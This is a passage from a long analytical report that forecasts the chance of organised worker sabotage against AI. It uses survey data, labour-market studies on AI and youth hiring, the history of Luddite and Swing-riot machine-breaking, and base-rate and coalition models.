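A broader definition of sabotage can push the figure higher still. A survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, reported by Fortune (2026), found that 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work manually. Working manually is sabotage only if it is meant to obstruct.

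A reasonable guess, based mainly on Omni Calculator's 5%, is that a few per cent of office workers deliberately sabotage AI, though Writer's 2025 figures mean the share could be higher. The 29% figure is not a suitable base rate for sabotage, and certainly not for organised sabotage, because none of these surveys asked whether people had acted together. The closest result is that 14% had talked others out of using AI, which is ordinary conversation.

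### Do workers withhold knowledge from AI?

Experiments can separate the effect of a threat from the character of the people who feel threatened. In the most relevant one, reported in *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) recruited 1,039 employed Americans through the online platform Prolific. Each participant watched one of two short videos about what AI could do at work. Both videos mentioned that AI might replicate some of the viewer's tasks, but only one explained that AI systems could learn those tasks from recordings and other data about employees.

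Participants who saw that explanation were less willing to document their work, demonstrate their skills on camera or accept more monitoring. Their average score on an index of unwillingness was 35% higher than the control group's, which doesn't mean that 35% of workers withheld something. Cullen and colleagues also asked whether people would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems if their employer was watching. An index of those responses was 19% higher, but the increase was not statistically significant.

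These answers describe what people expected to do. Cullen and colleagues also tested a real choice. Their participants earned money from surveys, work that AI can also learn to do. In the 2025 draft, most people agreed to let their answers train an AI model, and the explanation reduced the share by only about 3%. The effect was much larger in a later version with 971 participants. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the explanation turned down $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the control group. The later video mentioned the participants' own survey answers, which may have made the threat more vivid.

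Some participants gave up $10 to keep their knowledge out of an AI system. But refusing to sell data is open and lawful. Participants had no opportunity to supply false examples, so the experiment can't show whether workers would engage in data poisoning (putting false or harmful material into the data an AI system learns from).

Outside the laboratory, people also report hiding knowledge from colleagues. In a survey of 4,000 knowledge workers by the technology consultancy Adaptavist, 35% said they withheld knowledge to protect their jobs (Workplace Journal, *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds*). A survey of 311 Chinese employees, cited in *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*, linked awareness of AI to more knowledge hiding. Cullen and colleagues' study is better evidence that the threat itself changes behaviour, because it used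 random assignment.

### Do workers reduce their effort?

Cabrales, Hernández and Sánchez, in *Robots, labor markets and universal basic income*, found no effect of automation on effort. They paid 900 people, nearly all university students, to count letters and add numbers in two stages. In most versions, a more productive "robot" could replace a participant after the first stage, who would then lose the second stage's earnings. Output in the first stage was statistically the same whether or not replacement was possible.

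This does not isolate retaliation, because working harder made replacement less likely. Fear could have raised effort while resentment lowered it, leaving the average unchanged. The stakes were also small. Median earnings were about €12, and no one had a career to lose or a way to damage the robot.

Two other experiments show why workers who put in less effort or use AI less are not necessarily hostile to it. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people performed worse when working with robots than with other people, especially when the team shared its pay. The researchers attribute this to a lack of altruism towards robots and a lack of social pressure from them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often when an evaluator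 could see whether they did so, and their performance suffered. They were apparently worried about how they looked to the evaluator rather than about the AI.

The closest laboratory equivalent of machine-breaking would be an experiment in which people threatened by automation could pay to harm the machine's owner. In existing economics experiments, some participants pay to destroy other people's earnings even though they gain nothing, and economists disagree about whether they act out of spite or in response to unfair treatment. None of the automation experiments above offered that choice, so they aren't evidence for or against a modern version of the Luddites' response.

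### Everyday resistance

The political scientist James Scott used the term "everyday resistance" for the quiet ways people with little power protect themselves, such as working slowly, pretending not to understand, complying only in appearance and pilfering. These acts need little planning and avoid an open confrontation that the people would probably lose. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott described a Malaysian rice village where combine harvesters had taken away much of the poor's paid work. Without openly declaring a boycott, groups of women tried to withhold their labour from farmers who hired the machines. Unknown people also damaged some of the combines at night.

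Factory workers have used similar tactics against robots. Time's *Robot Sabotage*, written when robots were still new to most plants, describes a Dutch study by Gerrit Nijland, a professor of industrial robotics. Nijland found that workers most often sabotaged robots by covertly slowing them down, hoping managers would be disappointed with them. Workers who tamper with AI performance metrics have the same aim.

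Much of the avoidance in the 2026 surveys fits Scott's idea less well. In Omni Calculator's survey, the most common reason for limiting AI was pride in doing the work oneself (39%), and many people wanted their emails to sound genuine. Senior leaders who avoid AI are not resisting anyone more powerful, yet they were the most likely to have avoided it in secret (40%, compared with about 19% of employees who managed nobody).

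Quiet obstruction might replace open sabotage, because it is safer and often achieves enough. It might instead be a first step, if people turn to something more destructive when it fails. In the village Scott studied, quiet obstruction and open sabotage happened side by side, which doesn't fully fit either idea. Researchers would need to follow the same workplaces over several years to find out which is right, but the surveys each questioned different people at a single point in time.

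In 1811 the Nottinghamshire knitters went from disabling frames to breaking them, but only after the hosiers had refused their demands. Employees who secretly do a task by hand instead of using AI make no demands, so managers have nothing to refuse. In Software Finder's survey, only 6% of workers thought managers knew very accurately how often employees used new AI tools. Low reported resistance could therefore mean either that employees are content or that they have become good at hiding their resistance.

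### Union bargaining over AI

Unions can obstruct an employer's plans for AI without sabotage. They can negotiate limits on its use, reject a contract or call a lawful strike. The employer then knows who is objecting and what would end the dispute. In 2023 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won contract terms that, according to Cullen and colleagues, barred studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

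Cullen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for employees to bargain together. Suppose ten employees know the same procedures. An employer may need records from only a few of them to train a useful AI system, so each employee who sells data weakens the position of the other nine. If the group can jointly refuse, the employer has to offer all ten a share of the gains, and they no longer have a reason to hide what they know. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, such as the opposition of younger Pacific dockworkers to their union's 1960 deal.

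Employees without a collective voice may still be able to object openly, but some find it difficult. In Software Finder's survey, 24% said they would be uncomfortable telling a manager they would rather not use a new AI tool. Some covert avoidance may come from that discomfort rather than hostility to AI. A survey that counts every refusal as sabotage groups these employees with union members taking part in a lawful, open refusal and with people who falsify results.

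## Do today's economic conditions resemble those before earlier outbreaks?

Today's economic conditions only partly resemble those before earlier outbreaks. Since late 2022, young people have found it harder to get work in occupations that use AI heavily, and many workers expect worse to come, as the Yorkshire croppers did in 1812. But in mid-2026 the United States had low unemployment, experienced workers had mostly kept their jobs, and the estimated loss of pay was small compared with that of 1830. A recession would bring conditions much closer to those before the earlier outbreaks.

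### Lost pay

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimate that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. They used records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to score 321 occupations by the share of their tasks that involved AI, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if the share was at least half. They measured wage growth as the total change from average pay in 2015–22 to average pay in 2023–25, not as a yearly rate.

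Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, and the result depends heavily on that definition. The difference was 1.9% with a threshold of 40% of tasks. At 60%, it was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. The strictest definition gave the smallest loss, although Edlich and Slok interpret the result as a sign that more exposed jobs suffered more.

Their calculations may not quite match their description either. They give a result for blue-collar jobs, but none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so they probably used the exposure score itself in at least some calculations. If they did this for the 6.7%, that figure would describe the gap between a job that uses AI for every task and one that uses it for none, although no occupation in their data scored above 75%.

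Customer service representatives make up nearly half of the 5.8 million people in the highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok report that their real pay rose 2.6% while their numbers fell 5.3%. Programmers' pay fell 6.1% and their employment fell 17.2%. Across all the highly exposed occupations, Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment, but sampling error means the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth.

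Even a loss of 6.7% would be much less than a farm labourer stood to lose to a threshing machine, since threshing could provide half of his winter income. The estimate for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations is higher, at 10.7%, but has the same weaknesses.

Lichtenberg suggests that lower pay may explain why employees say they sabotage AI, but there is no direct evidence for this. Edlich and Slok did not study sabotage, and the self-described saboteurs in Writer's survey most often cited fear for their jobs.

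### Fewer openings for young people

The evidence on jobs is better than the evidence on pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Employment at the firms in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

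The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. If it had been 100 in both groups at the start, it would have ended at 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the less exposed one:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. This gap is the study's headline figure, but it does not mean that jobs fell by 19%, because about half of it came from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025 by the same measure.

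Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay did not change in the same way. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers with their tasks.

Hiring changed similarly in France. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively showed no clear change in total employment relative to other firms.

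Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

### Why the studies differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measure different things. A firm that hires fewer people can keep the same headcount if it also loses fewer, so the French results are consistent with one another and with the American finding of fewer openings for the young but no general loss of jobs.

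Pay is harder to compare. Edlich and Slok used the average wage in each occupation, which tends to rise when a firm stops hiring junior staff, even if nobody gets a raise. That could hide some pay cuts. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found that people in jobs with more AI exposure earned slightly more. This does not contradict Edlich and Slok's result, because well-paid jobs are more likely to involve AI, and pay can be high while growing slowly.

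Economists disagree about why youth hiring fell. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between occupations kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they accept that the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

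The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the education that each occupation requires. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for graduates, or AI may mainly affect jobs that need a degree, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The study can't show which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their results as proof that AI is the cause.

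An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not. They list the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible causes of recent trends.

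A forecaster of sabotage also needs to know what workers believe. People who can't find a job may blame AI even if interest rates are responsible, and the expectation of losses was enough to make the croppers act. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, but it cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. Genre and Parpais report that employers expect some losses too. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

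### Can people find other work?

Displaced workers were less likely to riot when they could find other work, and by that measure the risk of unrest in the United States looked low in July 2026. Anthropic's head of economics, whom Lichtenberg cites, put unemployment at 4.2%, with roughly one job opening for each unemployed person. Work was harder to find in Canada. HCAMag's *Job vacancies steady in 4th quarter* gives an unemployment rate of 6.8% at the end of 2025 and 3.1 unemployed people for each vacancy.

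National averages can hide trouble in particular occupations. The Bank of Canada found that it had become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed occupations, relative to other occupations, although workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave a job. Contract endings in France may have fallen for a similar reason, with employees staying in their jobs because they have fewer others to move to.

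AI might also close off the occupations that displaced workers would normally move into. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out the arguments on each side. Many earlier machines affected one sector over several decades and left people with related tasks, such as loading materials. AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. A programmer who became a software tester, financial analyst or customer service representative, for example, would still be in an occupation that Apollo lists as highly exposed.

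Tawil also describes the opposing view that AI will make the economy richer and so create demand for new kinds of work. About 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Physical work and work that depends on human contact are also harder to automate, though people trained for office jobs may not be well placed to do either.

The payroll data support the optimists' view so far, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10% in occupations less exposed to AI. The true figure may be lower, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster. The data also don't show whether the people who took these jobs had been shut out of office work, or whether they were satisfied with the jobs.

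### Are the losses in one trade or place?

The first rounds of redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, according to DG Trésor. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for the French statistics office INSEE, found that employment in computer programming had been declining for about two years in both France and the United States, mainly affecting young people entering the field. The industry's output was still growing, which could make the job losses seem unfair but also means employers can afford to make concessions.

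Programming is therefore the clearest case of losses in one trade. It is less clear whether the losses are also concentrated in particular places. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work on which places are most exposed and which could adapt, but an exposed place has not necessarily lost work. The frames broken in 1811 were in villages where most families depended on knitting, and there is no sign yet of similarly dependent communities losing their work to AI.

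The workers affected are also different. The Nottinghamshire knitters were trained men defending their position, whereas in 2026 trained staff have mostly kept their jobs and young people struggle to get hired. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that employment of older workers in two occupations exposed to AI stayed fairly stable or grew, and that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

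This makes organised sabotage at work less likely for now. Someone a firm never hired has no access to its systems, no workmates there and no employer to bargain with. In this respect young jobseekers resemble the scattered spinners of Wiltshire more than the scribblers. But jobseekers can find others in the same position online, while the spinners had no easy way to do so.

### Unions, elections and data centres

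Workers today have more lawful ways to object than the Luddites did, including voting and joining a union. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and unions mainly represent people who already have jobs, so they offer little to a graduate who can't find a first job.

The midterm elections of November 2026 let voters express their views, but not on AI specifically. Reuters reported that month, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, that investors were worried the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it has not yet been able to pass or reject protections for workers. A bill that raised hopes and then failed would resemble the knitters' rejected petitions more closely than anything so far.

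Opponents of data centres already have a record of success. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI research and security-testing firm 10a Labs, counted 75 projects that local opposition disrupted between January and March 2026. The projects were worth $130 billion, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*, and opponents achieved about as much in those three months as in all of 2025. Local groups were active in 49 states, and legislators introduced 14 statewide measures that quarter.

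These figures measure disruption, and a disrupted project may still go ahead later. They also end before the attacks of April 2026, so they can't show whether lawful opposition grew or shrank after the violence. In Maine the governor blocked a moratorium on data centres but said she would sign a slightly different version. This left opponents a lawful way to continue, which the House of Lords had not offered the knitters in 1812.

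Public opinion has also moved towards the opponents. In a poll by Heatmap Pro, a majority of Americans said they would "strongly" oppose a data centre near their home. Nine months earlier, opinion had been about evenly divided. More opposition could mean more anger when officials approve a project, but it also gives opponents a better chance of winning at the ballot box. But the Indianapolis shooting shows that a working political process does not restrain everyone.

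Limits on data centres do little for people who lose work. A data centre can serve customers anywhere, so stopping one in an Indiana county would not protect call centre jobs there. Residents who worry about noise, water or electricity can get what they want from a local council, while a customer service worker would need an employer or a national government to act.

### Unemployment insurance and the Poor Law

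Under the Poor Law before 1834, each parish paid for its own poor through a tax on local property. If many labourers lost their threshing work at once, a few local taxpayers had to support them all. Unemployment insurance today spreads the cost across a whole country, or a state in the US, so it can better withstand the collapse of one local trade.

Unemployment insurance is less suited to the losses that AI seems to be causing. In most American states, it usually pays about half of a worker's previous wages, up to a limit, for up to 26 weeks. Claimants normally need a recent record of earnings, so someone who has never had a job gets nothing. The insurance also doesn't compensate workers who keep a full-time job but miss a pay rise. A young labourer in 1830 could at least ask his parish for relief without having worked for a minimum period, though the relief was meagre and often humiliating.

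Tawil notes that governments have a poor record of retraining and compensating workers who lost jobs to robots or foreign trade. Such support would matter most if employers began to dismiss experienced staff, because they have mortgages and families and would find it hardest to start again.

### Possible triggers

All the largest British outbreaks of the early nineteenth century came during slumps. In autumn 2026 there were signs that another slump might be coming. An index of chip-makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). In March, Adjerad and Vermersch had warned that a correction in AI markets would hit the American economy hard.

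A fall in share prices is not a recession, and it could make sabotage either more or less likely. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, residents would have fewer to oppose, and AI companies might raise prices, slowing adoption. But firms that already use AI could keep using it to cut costs when sales fell. Laid-off workers would then compete with young people already struggling to find a first job.

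Rising electricity prices could draw people into unrest even if they don't object to AI at work, much as bread prices widened the unrest of 1812. Higher bills would be most dangerous if residents could link them to a single nearby data centre, whether or not it was the main cause.

### Past and present conditions

The marks in this table are judgements for late 2026, mainly about the United States. "Partial" means that a condition applies to some groups or that the evidence for it is mixed.

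| Condition | Before earlier outbreaks | Mark | What would change the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss of income | Threshing machines threatened up to half of winter income | Partial | To present: payroll records show pay falling by a tenth or more in a large occupation |
| Fear of future losses | Croppers expected shearing frames to end their trade | Present | To partial: polls show far fewer people expecting AI to cost jobs |
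| Few other jobs | Southern farm villages had little other winter work | Partial | To present: young people's employment also falls in occupations with little AI |
| Losses in one trade | Knitters, croppers and weavers each faced their own crisis | Partial | To present: mass dismissals of experienced programmers or customer service staff |
| Losses in one place | Whole villages depended on knitting | Unknown | To present: unemployment jumps in towns that rely on one exposed industry |
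| Affected people work together | Croppers and scribblers shared workshops | Absent | To partial: large offices or call centres announce cuts while staff are still there |
| No effective voice over jobs | Parliament repealed old protections and rejected petitions | Partial | To present: employers refuse to bargain over AI and legislators reject new protections |
| No effective voice over data centres | No close equivalent | Partial | To present: states or courts overrule local refusals |
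| Weak income support | Parishes paid meagre relief from local taxes | Partial | To absent: benefits cover new entrants and workers whose pay falls |
| General slump | Trade or harvests failed before the main waves | Absent in July 2026 | To present: unemployment rises for several months and job openings fall |
| Sharp rise in living costs | Wheat prices reached double their 1790s average in 1812 | Unknown | To present: household electricity bills jump in areas with new data centres |

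## What can be forecast from this record?

A campaign of sabotage by displaced workers is unlikely in any one industrial democracy over the next five years, but the probability is very uncertain. The five-year probability is about 25% when estimated from Britain's record up to 1830, and under 1% when estimated from the record of industrial democracies since 1850. An illustrative figure for the United States is 4%, which depends mostly on how much weight each record gets. Further attacks by lone individuals and small ideological groups are far more likely, so they need a separate forecast.

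### Defining the event

People can score a forecast only if they can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, show how much the wording matters. *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89% in April 2026. *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, which runs to the end of 2029, stood at 25% in October 2025.

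Six months of news may explain part of the gap, but the rules also differ. The 25% question requires more than 24 hours of downtime, destroyed hardware or repairs costing over $50,000. It also requires wide agreement that the attackers wanted to limit the risks of AI, including job displacement. The 89% question has no fixed threshold, so its creator judges each case. In early April 2026, Iranian news agencies reported that an American-Israeli air strike had damaged a university computing centre in Tehran, and traders argued over whether a military strike counted as opposing AI development. Later that month the creator ruled that the attack on Sam Altman's home was too minor to count, but was still undecided about the air strike, so the 89% partly reflected how traders expected the creator to rule.

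Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a complex coordinated terrorist attack (CCTA) in the US* (2026) separates organised attacks from lone ones by requiring several perpetrators "working in concert". It also fixes a country, a deadline and a minimum of five deaths. A similar question about displaced workers could have these terms:

- **Who:** at least ten people acting together, most of those identified having lost work or pay because of AI or being in dispute with an employer over it.
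- **How many sites:** at least five within 90 days.
- **What damage:** deliberate damage to AI equipment, software or data, costing at least $1 million in total.
- **Where:** the United States.
- **By when:** between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031.

These terms exclude strikes, a single costly warehouse fire and attacks by anarchist cells. The hardest term to verify is who took part. If the police catch nobody, the answer has to be no, even when displaced workers were responsible. Some of the Luddites' attacks would have failed this test because their neighbours protected them.

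Attacks that don't involve displaced workers have a different history. Lubrano (2026) describes anti-technology extremism as decades old but increasingly visible. According to *Beyond Misuse*, the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, carried out 239 significant arsons or bombings between 1995 and 2010, or about 15 a year. Several attacks on AI targets took place between November 2025 and September 2026, so at least one more in the next five years is close to certain. A forecast that combined such attacks with campaigns by workers would make those campaigns look close to certain too.

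The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries, excluding blocked attempts. Its forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened, so their score was 0.04² = 0.0016. A forecast of 89% would have scored a much worse 0.79. A single result is weak evidence of skill, though, because events with a 4% probability should happen one time in 25.

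### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster judges comparable. Britain had nine main waves of machine-breaking in the 156 years from 1675 to 1830:

9 ÷ 156 ≈ 0.058

That is 5.8% a year, or about one wave every seventeen years. If waves came at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in five years would be:

1 − e^(−5 × 0.058) ≈ 0.25

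A rough calculation for industrial democracies since 1850 can assume ten countries averaging 100 years each, or 1,000 country-years. No well-known case is a clear match. The pressmen at *The Washington Post* damaged one workplace, and CLODO had political aims. The closest is Sheffield in the 1850s and 1860s, where union members disabled equipment, although they were quarrelling over dues and most could not yet vote. Counting Sheffield as one wave gives a rate of 0.1% per country per year.

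| Reference class | Waves | Years | Rate per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1675–1830 | 9 | 156 | 5.8% | 25% |
| Britain, 1768–1830 | 7 | 63 | 11% | 43% |
| Britain, 1802–1830 | 6 | 29 | 21% | 64% |
| Industrial democracies since 1850 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The same, if ten waves went unnoticed | 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5% |

The highest five-year probability in the table is more than a hundred times the lowest. The democratic count is weaker than the British one because it relies on a few famous cases rather than a systematic search. But even adding ten missed waves would raise the democratic rate to only about a fifth of the British rate.

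The British figures are probably too high as a guide to longer periods, because each count begins and ends with a wave and so leaves out the quiet years on either side. Extending the first count to 1900 would add seventy years and at most two waves, reducing the rate to between 4% and 5%. The rate also depends on how a wave is defined. The jenny riots of 1768–81 count as one wave here, but counting them as four separate outbreaks in Lancashire and Somerset would raise the first rate to 7.7%.

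Waves also clustered in time. Five of the nine began in the twenty years from 1811 to 1830. In their newspaper search, Caprettini and Voth found far fewer attacks on machines in the seven decades before 1830 than took place in the second half of that year. This contrast is exaggerated, because they read only about a third of the matching articles and the papers missed many attacks. But the clustering is real, so an average rate is too high for a calm year and too low for a slump.

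The probability of a wave depends on how many countries the forecast covers, as well as on the period. If the probability is 0.1% a year in one country, it is about 1% a year that at least one of ten such countries has a wave, assuming the countries are independent of one another.

### Adjusting for machines and contagion

Riots in 1830 were more common in parishes with a recorded threshing machine, and it is tempting to use the ratio to adjust a forecast for a country where AI has spread:

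26.1% ÷ 13.6% ≈ 1.9

The ratio of 1.9 applies only to a starting rate from places without the new machines. The British rate of 5.8% a year comes from a period when the machines were spreading, so multiplying it by 1.9, to get 11%, would count their effect twice.

A bigger problem is that the ratio compares parishes during a single wave. It helps predict where riots will happen once a wave has begun, but not whether a wave will begin.

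Some of the local influences have no obvious modern equivalent either. Parishes with more men relative to women in 1801 had less unrest in 1830. Caprettini and Voth suggest that these parishes had sent fewer men to fight Napoleon, and that returning soldiers played a part in the riots elsewhere. An adjustment taken from 1830 would include the effects of such conditions.

Contagion affects whether a first attack becomes a campaign. Suppose each attack independently sets off a random number of others. If the average number is 0.1, as in the week-by-week study of the Swing riots, the chance that one attack grows into a series of five or more is under one in a thousand. With an average of 0.73, from the model with the larger multiplier, the chance is about 20%. At the height of the unrest, when each riot led to about 1.7 more, the chance would have been 72%.

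This range is too wide for a precise adjustment. The British waves are also outbreaks that had already spread, so multiplying their rate by a contagion effect would again be double counting. The people who copied one another in 1830 were neighbours with similar work and wages. Someone who reads about an attack on AI online may live far away and have nothing in common with the attacker, so contagion could be much stronger or weaker.

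### Is AI too different from earlier machines?

The British record deserves less weight if AI differs from earlier machines in ways that discourage attacks. Breaking a stocking frame put it out of use, but an AI model can keep running on servers elsewhere after one copy is destroyed. The Luddites could walk to a village workshop at night, whereas data centres have guards and are often far from the people whose jobs AI affects. Office workers may be scattered across cities or work from home, which makes it harder to organise in secret. Rinehart (2026), in *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, rejects the comparison with the Luddites' era, although he sees a dark form of anti-technology politics taking shape.

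The argument about copying is stronger for people who want to get rid of the technology than for collective bargaining by riot, where workers only need to cost their employer money. The miners who smashed pumping engines in 1789 did not want to abolish pumps. Workers in a pay dispute might likewise damage whatever their employer depended on, even if other firms could still use the same model.

The infrastructure is also more concentrated than the software. Virginia has roughly 13% of the world's data centre capacity, according to State of AI Report's *AI infrastructure politics*, and data centres use up to 26% of the state's electricity, according to *Beyond Misuse*. Guards may protect the buildings, but attackers could target less protected people instead. *Beyond Misuse* describes several cases in which animal rights extremists intimidated researchers into leaving their field. These cases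 are a warning about ideological campaigns, but there is no sign that displaced workers would do the same.

Speed could make AI more dangerous than earlier machines. *Beyond Misuse* describes a "tempo problem", in which the technology spreads faster than labour protections, retraining and welfare can adapt. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while electricity took decades to reach nearly every American home. The share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. But an organisation counts as a user even if a few employees summarising documents are its only users, so these figures greatly overstate how fast people are losing work. Displaced workers may still have fewer jobs to move to if AI spreads through many occupations at once. They can also find one another online far faster than news travelled between villages in 1830.

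People may also react before the losses arrive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that forecasts of gradual change leave out conflict and collective action. He says the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society before such AI exists, just as a false belief that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. The Yorkshire croppers support part of this argument, because they attacked machines that had not yet ended their trade. But Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he also expects opposition to slow or redirect the technology, which could remove the grievance.

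### Why victims may fail to unite

People with a shared grievance may not act together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a mathematical model to explain why. They distinguish current victims, such as artists who have already lost income to AI, from future victims, who are not yet affected. Current victims need help, but future victims would have to make a sacrifice now to avoid a loss later.

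In the model, a movement that wants to limit AI to helping people fights a series of battles against a movement that wants AI to replace them. The first is divided into *m* parts and the second into *n*. The winner of each battle takes one part from the other side, and a side loses when it has no parts left. Having more parts gives a side more chances to recover from a defeat, but makes each part weaker.

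Let *s* be the total strength of the replacement side divided by that of its opponents. In the simplest version, the opponents' chance of winning each battle is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x = sm ÷ n

Their chance of winning the whole conflict is:

q = (1 − x^m) ÷ (1 − x^(m+n))

(If x is exactly 1, the chance is m ÷ (m + n).)

If the replacement side is four times as strong as its opponents and has ten parts, the opponents win 60% of the time when they are completely united, 39% when they form two groups and 0.1% when they form five. If the replacement side is only twice as strong, however, two groups do slightly better than one (84% against 80%). Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the replacement side is strong enough.

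Each member then decides whether to support greater unity. Uniting costs a member *c* once and raises the chance of victory from q₀ to q₁. Victory is worth *b* a year, and *r* measures how heavily the member discounts the future. The member supports unity if:

b × (q₁ − q₀) ÷ (e^r − 1) > c

If unity raises the chance of victory from 39% to 60%, a patient member with r = 0.05 would accept a cost of up to about four years' benefit. An impatient one with r = 0.5 would accept only about a third of one year's benefit. Park and Tegmark list five reasons why members might wait and see:

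- Myopia: they care too little about their future.
- Naivety: they underestimate how much AI will harm them compared with the cost of acting.
- Collaborationism: they think they will gain if AI replaces people.
- Defeatism: they think the movement will lose whatever they do.
- Complacency: they think it will win whatever they do.

Defeatism and complacency are opposite beliefs, but both lead members to see no benefit in uniting. Park and Tegmark give digital artists as an example of waiting too long. In 2022 many artists thought the threat from AI images was overhyped, but the images improved greatly within a year.

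The model explains weak opposition better than it predicts sabotage. It assumes that a larger coalition forms only if every member agrees, but the sixteen men who attacked the Loughborough lace factory in 1816 did not need the consent of every lace worker. Even if divisions prevent a mass campaign, small gangs might still act. The evidence is also mainly illustrative. Park and Tegmark quote statements by AI executives that could encourage the five attitudes, but they accept that such statements do not prove an intention to divide opponents.

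Opponents of AI had not united by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?*, which required at least 10,000 attendees, resolved no. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most people did not yet feel strongly enough to march.

### Three conditional forecasts

One way to use both historical records is to decide how closely a scenario resembles Britain before 1830 and average the two five-year probabilities accordingly. If the British record gets a weight *w*, the forecast is:

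w × 25% + (1 − w) × 0.5%

These illustrations apply to the American event defined earlier. The weights are judgements, not estimates from data.

| Scenario | Weight on the British record | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wage pressure | 5% | About 2% |
| Sharp white-collar recession | 20% | About 5% |
| Broad automation with few alternatives | 60% | About 15% |

When wage pressure is slow, pay falls behind in some occupations but most people keep their jobs. The losses are spread over years and across many employers, so workers have little reason to act at the same time, and those who object can do so quietly or look for a better job.

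A sharp white-collar recession would give many people the same grievance at once, as the slump of 1811 did. Employers might dismiss experienced staff who know one another and the firm's systems. But dismissed staff usually lose access to those systems, most could claim unemployment insurance, and many would expect to find work when the economy recovered.

Broad automation would remove that expectation. It could also weaken strikes, which replaced machine-breaking partly because employers needed their workers back. Park and Tegmark expect people to lose economic and then political bargaining power if AI makes their work unnecessary. Voters could still demand income support or limits on AI before that happened, so this forecast does not rely only on the British record. But the low rate since 1850 offers little reassurance in this scenario, because no industrial democracy has yet been through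 it.

If the three scenarios were the only possibilities and their chances were 65%, 25% and 10%, the overall forecast would be about 4%. A different reference class could change it a great deal. Using Britain from 1802 to 1830, with its 64% chance of a wave in five years, would raise the forecast for broad automation from 15% to about 39%.

### What others have forecast

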